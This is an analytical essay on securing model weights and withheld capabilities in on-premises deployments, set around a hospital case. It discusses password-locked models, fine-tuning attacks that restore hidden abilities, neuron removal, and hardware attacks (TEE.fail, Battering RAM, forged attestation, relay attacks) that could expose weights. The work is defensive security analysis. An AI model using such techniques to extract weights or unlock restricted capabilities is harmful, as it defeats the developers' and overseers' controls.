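Password locking makes an ability depend on a secret phrase in the prompt, but removes nothing from the model. El Feghali and colleagues describe three versions. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the password was present. Tang and colleagues trained models to refuse every instruction without the right key. SudoLM, from Liu and colleagues, locks only particular areas of knowledge and leaves the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged.

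In all three, the model has the locked ability on every request, and the password only affects whether the model uses it. Someone who can retrain the model can teach it to behave as though the password were always there, without learning the password. This is why Greenblatt and colleagues needed so few examples.

For the hospital's developer, a password in the prompt would be worse than SecNeuron, because the hospital would have all the coding neurons as unencrypted weights and any employee who knew the password could share it with everyone else.

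### Tiered models under attack

In the Tiered Language Models of El Feghali and colleagues, the key rearranges weights and never appears in the prompt. For the 180-million-parameter model, the key consists of 880 swaps, of which two exchange attention heads between layers and 878 exchange MLP neurons.

Their fine-tuning attack, which trained the public arrangement on half of the invented biographies, follows the same logic as Deeb and Roger's test. El Feghali and colleagues ran it from three starting points:

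- an ordinary model that had never seen any of the biographies
- a tiered model before its private training
- a tiered model whose keyed arrangement had memorised all 400 people.

All three models learned the attacker's half at about the same speed. None of them could recall anything about the other half, even after 100 passes through the training text. In Deeb and Roger's experiment, a similar attack restored 88% of the original accuracy. The tiered model therefore hides facts much better than the unlearning they tested, at least on this small scale. The comparison with models that had never learned the facts makes this a good test, because it shows that the hidden memory gave the attacker no head start.

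El Feghali and colleagues drew each person's details at random, so the held-out facts could come only from the hidden memory. This makes the facts well suited to detecting a leak, but the test cannot show whether a user could teach the public arrangement a skill, because practice on some examples of a skill helps with others, while learning some of these facts does not help with the rest.

Experiments by El Feghali and colleagues suggest that a user could train a withheld capability back into a model. They trained an ordinary model with 180 million parameters on two billion tokens of Spanish, and it became about as good at Spanish as the keyed arrangement of a tiered model. A LoRA adapter of only 3 MiB also matched the keyed arrangement. The tiered model's Spanish training took about two and a half hours on eight H100s. A user with plenty of Spanish text but no key could probably teach the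 public arrangement Spanish in a similar time.

The same goes for following instructions. El Feghali and colleagues trained the keyed arrangement of a 650-million-parameter model on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. Within 500 steps, its win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark, judged by gpt-oss-120b, rose from about 50% to over 85%, while the public arrangement's fell to about 15%. (These figures add up to about 100%, so the judge may have compared the arrangements with each other, in which case the public one did not necessarily get worse.) But anyone can download Alpaca and train the public arrangement on it.

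These experiments do not show whether Spanish in the keyed arrangement would make the public arrangement learn Spanish faster, because El Feghali and colleagues ran their fine-tuning attack only on the biographies. They used languages and invented facts as stand-ins for sensitive abilities, which their models were too small to have.

### Guessing the key

An attacker might instead know part of the key. El Feghali and colleagues applied random portions of it, from 5% upwards, and averaged the results of 100 attempts at each level. Even when only 88 of the 880 swaps were missing, the model recalled almost nothing.

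An attacker who guesses a few swaps correctly sees no gain in recall, which is encouraging. But El Feghali and colleagues counted a token as recalled only if it was the model's top choice. The probability of the right token could rise well before it becomes the top choice, and an attacker who already knows some of the private facts could watch for that rise. They say they did not test searches for the key or attacks that combine weight analysis with knowledge of the task.

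An attacker can also learn something about the key from the weights. After private training, the MLP neurons that the key moves tend to have smaller weights than the others. An attacker who knew how many neurons to look for and picked those with the smallest weights would be right about 54% of the time in the model trained on biographies and 52% in the one trained on Spanish. In a model with three levels of access, the same method was right only a third of the time. The method doesn't show which neurons to swap with each other. El Feghali and colleagues suggest adding a penalty during training that keeps the neurons' weights similar in size.

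With the lock, the 180-million-parameter model needed about 6% more steps of ordinary training to reach a given loss. This slowdown seems acceptable for protecting private facts. If the method works at a larger scale, a developer with licensed medical records or confidential research could publish a tiered model, and an attacker would have no data from which to relearn the withheld facts. An attacker trying to restore coding ability, however, could find plenty of training text online.

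### Do tasks have their own neurons?

When SecNeuron removes neurons from a model, how much of an ability survives depends partly on whether tasks have their own neurons. For years, many researchers believed that a typical neuron serves several unrelated functions, because a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. If all neurons were shared in this way, removing the neurons for one task would always damage others.

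In October 2026, Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view is mostly wrong. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative responses as separate "poles" because they can mean different things. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. The remaining 2–4% are not yet understood.

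Other studies support this. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled a model's behaviour on a narrow grammar task with about 100 MLP neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, Cammarata and several colleagues describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise.

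Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Some researchers have broader doubts. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

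Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron with one function can serve many tasks. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps the model produce the word "John", both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer that removed this neuron to withhold hacking ability would also make the model a little worse at questions about the Bible.

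A developer therefore needs groups of neurons that matter to one task and not to others. These are harder to find than neurons with one clear job. Coding also uses abilities such as counting, logic and following instructions, and the hospital needs some of these for diagnosis. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to list every ability a task requires.

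Li and colleagues also found that some neurons make a model worse at a task. They located these by estimating how each neuron affects the probability of the right answer. To improve the model at a task, they doubled the responses of the helpful neurons and silenced the harmful ones, and they did the reverse to make it worse.

SecNeuron's importance score cannot make this distinction, because it measures how strongly a neuron responds, not how the response affects the model's output. Some of the neurons SecNeuron removes to withhold coding may have been making the model worse at coding. The score also ignores whether a response is positive or negative. In a model like Gemma-2, where neurons can respond either way, removing a neuron because its responses of one sign are to code also removes its responses of the other sign, which may have a different function.

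A better score could fix the first problem, but it would not change how many neurons a model uses at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to prevent their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that must be kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold because the largest model has many more neurons.

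A falling share helps SecNeuron because it leaves more room for tasks to use different neurons. But 21.5% is still more than the roughly 12% that SecNeuron removes to withhold one task. If Gemma-2-27B is similar and code is typical text, the hospital's copy still has at least two-fifths of the neurons that the full model uses on a given piece of code. The true share is probably higher, because the full model would not have used every removed neuron on that piece. This may partly explain why Gemma-2-27B keeps 50.8% accuracy on code.

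Training methods that confine an ability to chosen weights could leave less of it in the rest of the model. Roland and colleagues train a separate module for each sensitive subject, and El Feghali and colleagues train only the weights that the key rearranges. By contrast, the method of Rauba and colleagues, which Vanagas and colleagues used to lower settings in a finished model, has to start from whatever separation between abilities the model already has.

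At best, confining an ability during training makes the restricted model as hard to teach that ability as a model that never had it. The hospital could still use public programs to teach the model to code, with as much training as any other model of that size and quality would need.

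## Whether the hardware protects the weights from the machine's owner

A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents copying, retraining and pooling only as long as the hardware keeps the weights hidden. Chip makers designed server TEEs mainly for rented cloud servers, and a model is harder to protect in a hospital's own server room.

In a cloud, the company that owns the servers usually also runs the software that manages them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that a TEE lets a customer distrust the company's software while still trusting the company not to attack the chips physically. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) considers this trust reasonable because a company that tampered with its own servers would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

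The hospital owns the building, the circuit board and the chips, and nobody outside would see it open a server. It can also buy a second server of the same model to practise on, and it has no cloud business that tampering could put at risk.

### What the makers exclude

Asad and colleagues list several things that AMD's SEV-SNP does not guarantee, and some of them matter much more when the hospital is the host.

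| Outside the guarantee | What it means in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Keeping the service running | The hospital can switch the model off, which does little harm to the developer |
| Side channels | The hospital's administrators can time the protected software and interrupt it whenever they like |
| Bugs in the protected software | A crafted prompt might make the inference server reveal its memory |
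| Invasive physical attacks | The hospital can open the server at any time |
| A compromise of AMD's keys or firmware | The developer might accept a false attestation report |

Server TEEs give some physical protection because they encrypt main memory. Rezabek and colleagues note that this defeats passive attacks, such as reading the memory modules offline. Intel and AMD exclude active attacks, in which someone connects a device to the running machine, from their threat models.

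Sakurai (2026) writes in *TEE Anchor* that TEEs add memory encryption "in many designs", but TrustZone on phones does not encrypt memory.

The security writer Bruce Schneier objects to the makers' position, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what these enclaves are supposed to withstand. The makers can reply that they had already published their exclusions, AMD in 2020 and Intel in 2021. But many companies use TEEs because they do not want to trust whoever runs the machine. A developer that sends its model to the hospital uses them for the same reason, yet the exclusions leave the hospital responsible for physical security.

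### Three attacks on the memory bus

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that reads encrypted traffic on the memory bus, the set of wires between a processor and its memory modules. The attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, who presented *TEE.fail* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, while an earlier estimate for this kind of equipment was about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system, which the hospital's administrators already have.

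The attack works because server processors encrypt memory deterministically. As long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a memory location holds the blood groups of three patients in turn, and an observer sees the ciphertexts K7, Q2 and K7. The observer cannot decrypt them but knows that the first and third patients have the same blood group, and anyone who learns one of the two also knows the other. The danger is greatest for data with few possible values. Chuang and colleagues used repeated ciphertexts to recover secret keys.

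Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers used a stronger method that changed the ciphertext every time the processor wrote to memory. That method could protect only 512 MB, and servers need far more, so Intel switched to deterministic encryption to support up to 1 TB.

Chuang and colleagues obtained an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully updated. With it they could sign a report for any software on any computer, even software outside a TEE. They ran a language-model interface with no TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing checks, partly by presenting a GPU report from a different computer.

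They also recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. Ciphertext hiding, a feature of these processors, stops the host's software from seeing encrypted memory but does not hide the signals on the wires.

Two related attacks had appeared shortly before. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap, and a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM. SecurityWeek reports that both work only with DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works with DDR5 and so can be used against the latest confidential virtual machines. All three require physical access to the server.

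| Attack | Cost of device | What the device does | Products affected | What an attacker obtains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | up to $1,000 | reads encrypted memory traffic | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | secrets in SGX, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | under €50 | redirects protected addresses | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | access to protected memory, including attestation keys on Intel |
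| TEE.fail | under $1,000 | reads encrypted memory traffic | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and secrets from protected software on Intel and AMD |

The costs of the DDR4 devices come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) and from KU Leuven.

AMD's response, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also keeps such attacks out of scope. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) acknowledges that its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against physical attackers, and advises anyone relying on a machine to find out how its owner protects it physically.

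An attacker would probably learn little by watching the weights themselves cross the bus. Each encrypted block holds 16 bytes, or sixteen one-byte weights, so few blocks would repeat. A large model's weights also stay mostly in the GPU's own memory. But a hospital with a stolen attestation key could get the developer to send it the model's key, so it would not need to watch the bus.

### A root secret in older AMD processors

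*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attack needs no physical access, but the attacker must fully control the host's software and be able to replace its firmware. On many servers, an administrator can replace the firmware through the built-in management controller. Shen and Qin extracted the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys, and could then forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version.

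AMD had designed these keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not undermine newer versions. In simplified form, with three versions and a one-way hash H, the processor derives them like this:

- version 3 gets the root secret s
- version 2 gets H(s)
- version 1 gets H(H(s)).

Someone who breaks version 1 cannot work backwards to the value for version 3, but anyone who has s can calculate the values for every version. A Milan processor could therefore run old, vulnerable firmware while its report showed the newest version.

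Shen and Qin reported the attack to AMD in two parts. AMD issued a security brief about the part that runs the attacker's code on the security processor. It replied that its internal expert saw no need to act on the other part, the extraction of the root secret, because the attack depends on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. This reasoning is not very convincing, because AMD's fix for that vulnerability relied on attestation to reveal old firmware, and a forged attestation report defeats that protection.

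The developer can refuse to release keys to Milan processors, but a hospital with Milan servers would then have to replace them. Shen and Qin demonstrated the complete attack only on Milan, so it is not evidence that newer EPYC processors have the same flaw.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

Even a genuine report can mislead the developer if it comes from one machine and the encrypted connection ends at another. Attested TLS is meant to prevent this by combining attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Many versions check the report during the handshake, when the two sides agree on their encryption keys.

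*Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026) reports that this arrangement is vulnerable to relay attacks. An attacker in the middle passes on a genuine report from a real TEE, and the client sets up its encrypted connection with the attacker. Sardar used the automated protocol checker ProVerif to analyse seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The attacker does not need physical access and obtains whatever the client meant to send to the TEE. In the hospital case, the client is the developer's key service, which would be sending the decryption key for the weights.

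In March 2026, the vulnerability received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. It attracted wider attention in July, when SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) named Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products. Cocos AI had already published a security advisory, and Edgeless Systems followed in late July. That month, the Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its vulnerable code, and the engineers behind one proposed standard withdrew it. Sardar lists no acknowledgement from Meta and expects seven more vulnerabilities in this kind of attestation, with provisional severity scores of up to 9.8.

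Sakurai considers relay attacks less of a threat to well-designed versions. If the report covers the server's certificate, an attacker also needs a private key that should never leave the TEE, and Sakurai assumes that only a physical attack would reveal it. Needing a physical attack makes a relay attack much harder in a cloud, but it gives little protection in the hospital's server room, since the hospital can carry out a physical attack.

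However, a protocol is software, so developers can replace it, unlike the memory-encryption circuits in a processor. Sardar recommends attesting after the handshake, when the attestation can cover the keys that encrypt the actual data. The transport key in OPAQUE's standard would also defeat a relay, unless the report itself was forged.

Sardar compares severity scores and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison has no scores for TEE.fail and WireTap because neither has a CVE identifier, which reflects the hardware makers' decision to exclude physical attacks. A hospital's developer should probably worry more about TEE.fail than about a software flaw that an update can fix.

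### How far a stolen attestation key reaches

If the hospital had a stolen attestation key, it could use an ordinary computer to pass every check that the developer's key service makes. The service would then send the decryption key to that computer, which has no sealed memory, and the hospital would have the plaintext weights.

The transport key would not help here, because the impostor can put its own key in the forged report. A careful audit of the software would not help either, because the approved software does not have to be running.

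An attacker could also take the attestation key from a cheaper machine bought for the purpose, instead of from the server that the hospital uses for the model. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's customer forum, Elod points out that a thief could extract the key from a processor months or years before its next owner installs it. An honest hospital that bought second-hand processors could therefore have a machine whose attestation key someone else already has.

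How much one theft exposes depends on how the developer arranges its keys. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network that protects confidential contracts with SGX. All the computers that validate its transactions shared one master key, so extracting one computer's private key let them obtain the master key and read everyone's contracts. A developer that encrypts its whole model under one key for every customer has the same weakness.

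### Patches and revocation

Updates work well against many software attacks. Shen and Qin list several earlier attacks on SEV-SNP that AMD fixed with firmware or processor updates, each of which raised the version number in the attestation report. A developer that leases its keys can require the new version. This requirement helps even when the customer owns the hardware, as long as the customer cannot forge the version number.

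Updates have done less against physical attacks. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) describes an earlier attack that cost about $10 and broke SEV-SNP's attestation by making two addresses refer to the same memory. The makers responded by adding a check for such duplicates when the server starts. Battering RAM gets around this check because its device can behave normally at first and turn malicious later "with just a flip of a switch" (The Hacker News, 2025).

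Intel offers another defence against Battering RAM on its newer processors, an optional mode described in Intel (2026). The processor stores a short authentication code with each small unit of memory and checks it when reading the data back, so data that someone has altered or moved fails the check. The code takes up space that memory normally uses to correct errors, which makes the server somewhat less reliable. The mode also does not hide repeated values, so it should not be expected to stop TEE.fail.

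Processors would have to encrypt memory differently to stop TEE.fail. Intel has indicated that it cannot make this change to current processors through an update. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. De Meulemeester and Wilke note that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned the stronger cryptography that would solve the problem.

Software can reduce the leak by storing a changing number beside each piece of secret data, so that the ciphertext no longer repeats. A reader of Schneier's blog quotes a version that adds a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data, which would double the memory needed. The developer could do this for the secrets in its own disk image, but Intel would have to make a similar change to the Intel software that holds the attestation key.

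Revoking a stolen key prevents its further use, but someone has to notice the theft first, so revocation helps most against a key that is already circulating publicly. A hospital that used a forged report once, copied the weights and went on running the approved system would give the developer little reason for suspicion. Sakurai adds that a chip maker may take time to revoke a reported key, and recommends that organisations keep their own revocation lists.

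### Proof of where a machine stands

If hardware makers cannot stop physical attacks, a developer can try to release keys only to machines in places where nobody is likely to attempt one. Ordinary attestation does not show where a machine is, but several schemes add its location or at least identify an organisation that vouches for it.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors |
|---|---|---|
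| AMD's VLEK | a cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | the owner, cloud provider or fleet manager | Intel SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | the data-centre operator | Intel TDX in the prototype |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | several organisations with a shared register | any with a registered chip identifier |
| TEE Anchor | any organisation the developer trusts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA |

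TEE Anchor uses each processor's unique identifier. The organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate containing the identifier, and the developer's key service checks that it matches the one in the attestation report. Sakurai's prototype added about 5 milliseconds to the check.

Rezabek and colleagues' Data Center Execution Assurance design uses a second security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM). The data-centre operator certifies the TPM, and software ties the TPM's evidence to the TEE's report so that an attacker cannot combine evidence from two machines. Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds for the TPM, which would hardly matter for a service that releases a key once at start-up.

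Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, specify that Intel does not sign the endorsements. The hospital would be the natural signer for a server on its premises. Its signature would confirm that it owns the machine, which the developer already knows, but would not assure the developer that the hospital won't attack the memory bus. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines.

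The developer could still use the same identifiers for a narrower purpose, by recording those of the hospital's processors and refusing to release a key to any other machine. A thief with an attestation key from some other server could then not pose as the hospital, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to the processor it came from. Getting new processors straight from the manufacturer would also reduce the risk that someone had stolen their attestation keys before the hospital received them. But the hospital could still extract the attestation key from one of its own recorded processors.

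Proof of location becomes much stronger if the hospital agrees to run the model in an independent data centre. The data centre's operator would have custody of the server, and the hospital would have only remote access. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a trusted third party in this way. But this would defeat the purpose of a local model for a hospital that wants one because patient records must stay on its premises.

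### Sealing the server

If the server has to stay in the hospital, the remaining option is to make the hardware resist tampering. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's post, suggests that full physical protection would need the anti-tamper mechanisms of hardware security modules, the devices that banks and certificate authorities use to store keys. Many of these modules erase their keys when sensors detect an attempt to open them.

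A sealed enclosure around the processor, memory and GPUs would help even if the hospital were dishonest, because the hospital would have to defeat the seal before it could attach a device to the memory bus. The key service would also have to check that a machine has such an enclosure, for example against a list of processor identifiers signed by the company that assembled the machines. Otherwise the hospital could extract an attestation key from an unsealed server and present that instead.

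Enclosing a GPU server would be harder than enclosing a key-storage device, because the server is larger, produces far more heat and needs repairs. The developer or another trusted company would have to open and reseal the enclosure for each repair. A determined hospital could also spend months looking for a way past the sensors. With the enclosure, an attack would cost much more than a $1,000 memory device, but nobody has shown how much more for a server of this kind.

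De Meulemeester and Wilke say another possible solution is to integrate memory closely with the processor, leaving no easily accessible bus. They note that this limits the amount of memory and makes it inflexible. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 already have memory in the same package as the chip, but TEE.fail shows that this is not enough when attestation still relies on a processor with ordinary memory modules.

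### What broken hardware exposes when neurons have separate keys

If SecNeuron ran on an ordinary server, an attack on the memory bus would give the hospital nothing it did not already have. Inside a TEE, the attack would expose only the neurons that the hospital's keys decrypt.

The developer's key service should check the hospital's licence separately from the hardware report. Then a hospital licensed only for diagnosis cannot get the keys for coding, even if it forges a report that makes an ordinary computer look like a TEE.

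The limit fails if the coding keys have already reached the hospital's machine, for example because its researchers, but not its doctors, are allowed to use coding. It also fails if a software firm extracts the shared group keys from a broken TEE and publishes them.

Neuron-level encryption still reduces the number of customers who could leak an ability by breaking their hardware. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers, 200 of them licensed for coding, and each customer independently has a 0.1% chance of breaking its TEE and leaking its contents. If every TEE holds the full model, the chance that the coding ability leaks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If only the 200 licensed customers receive the coding keys, the chance is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. With a 1% chance per customer, the figures rise to more than 99.9% and about 87%, so separate keys make much less difference when the hardware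 is easy to break.
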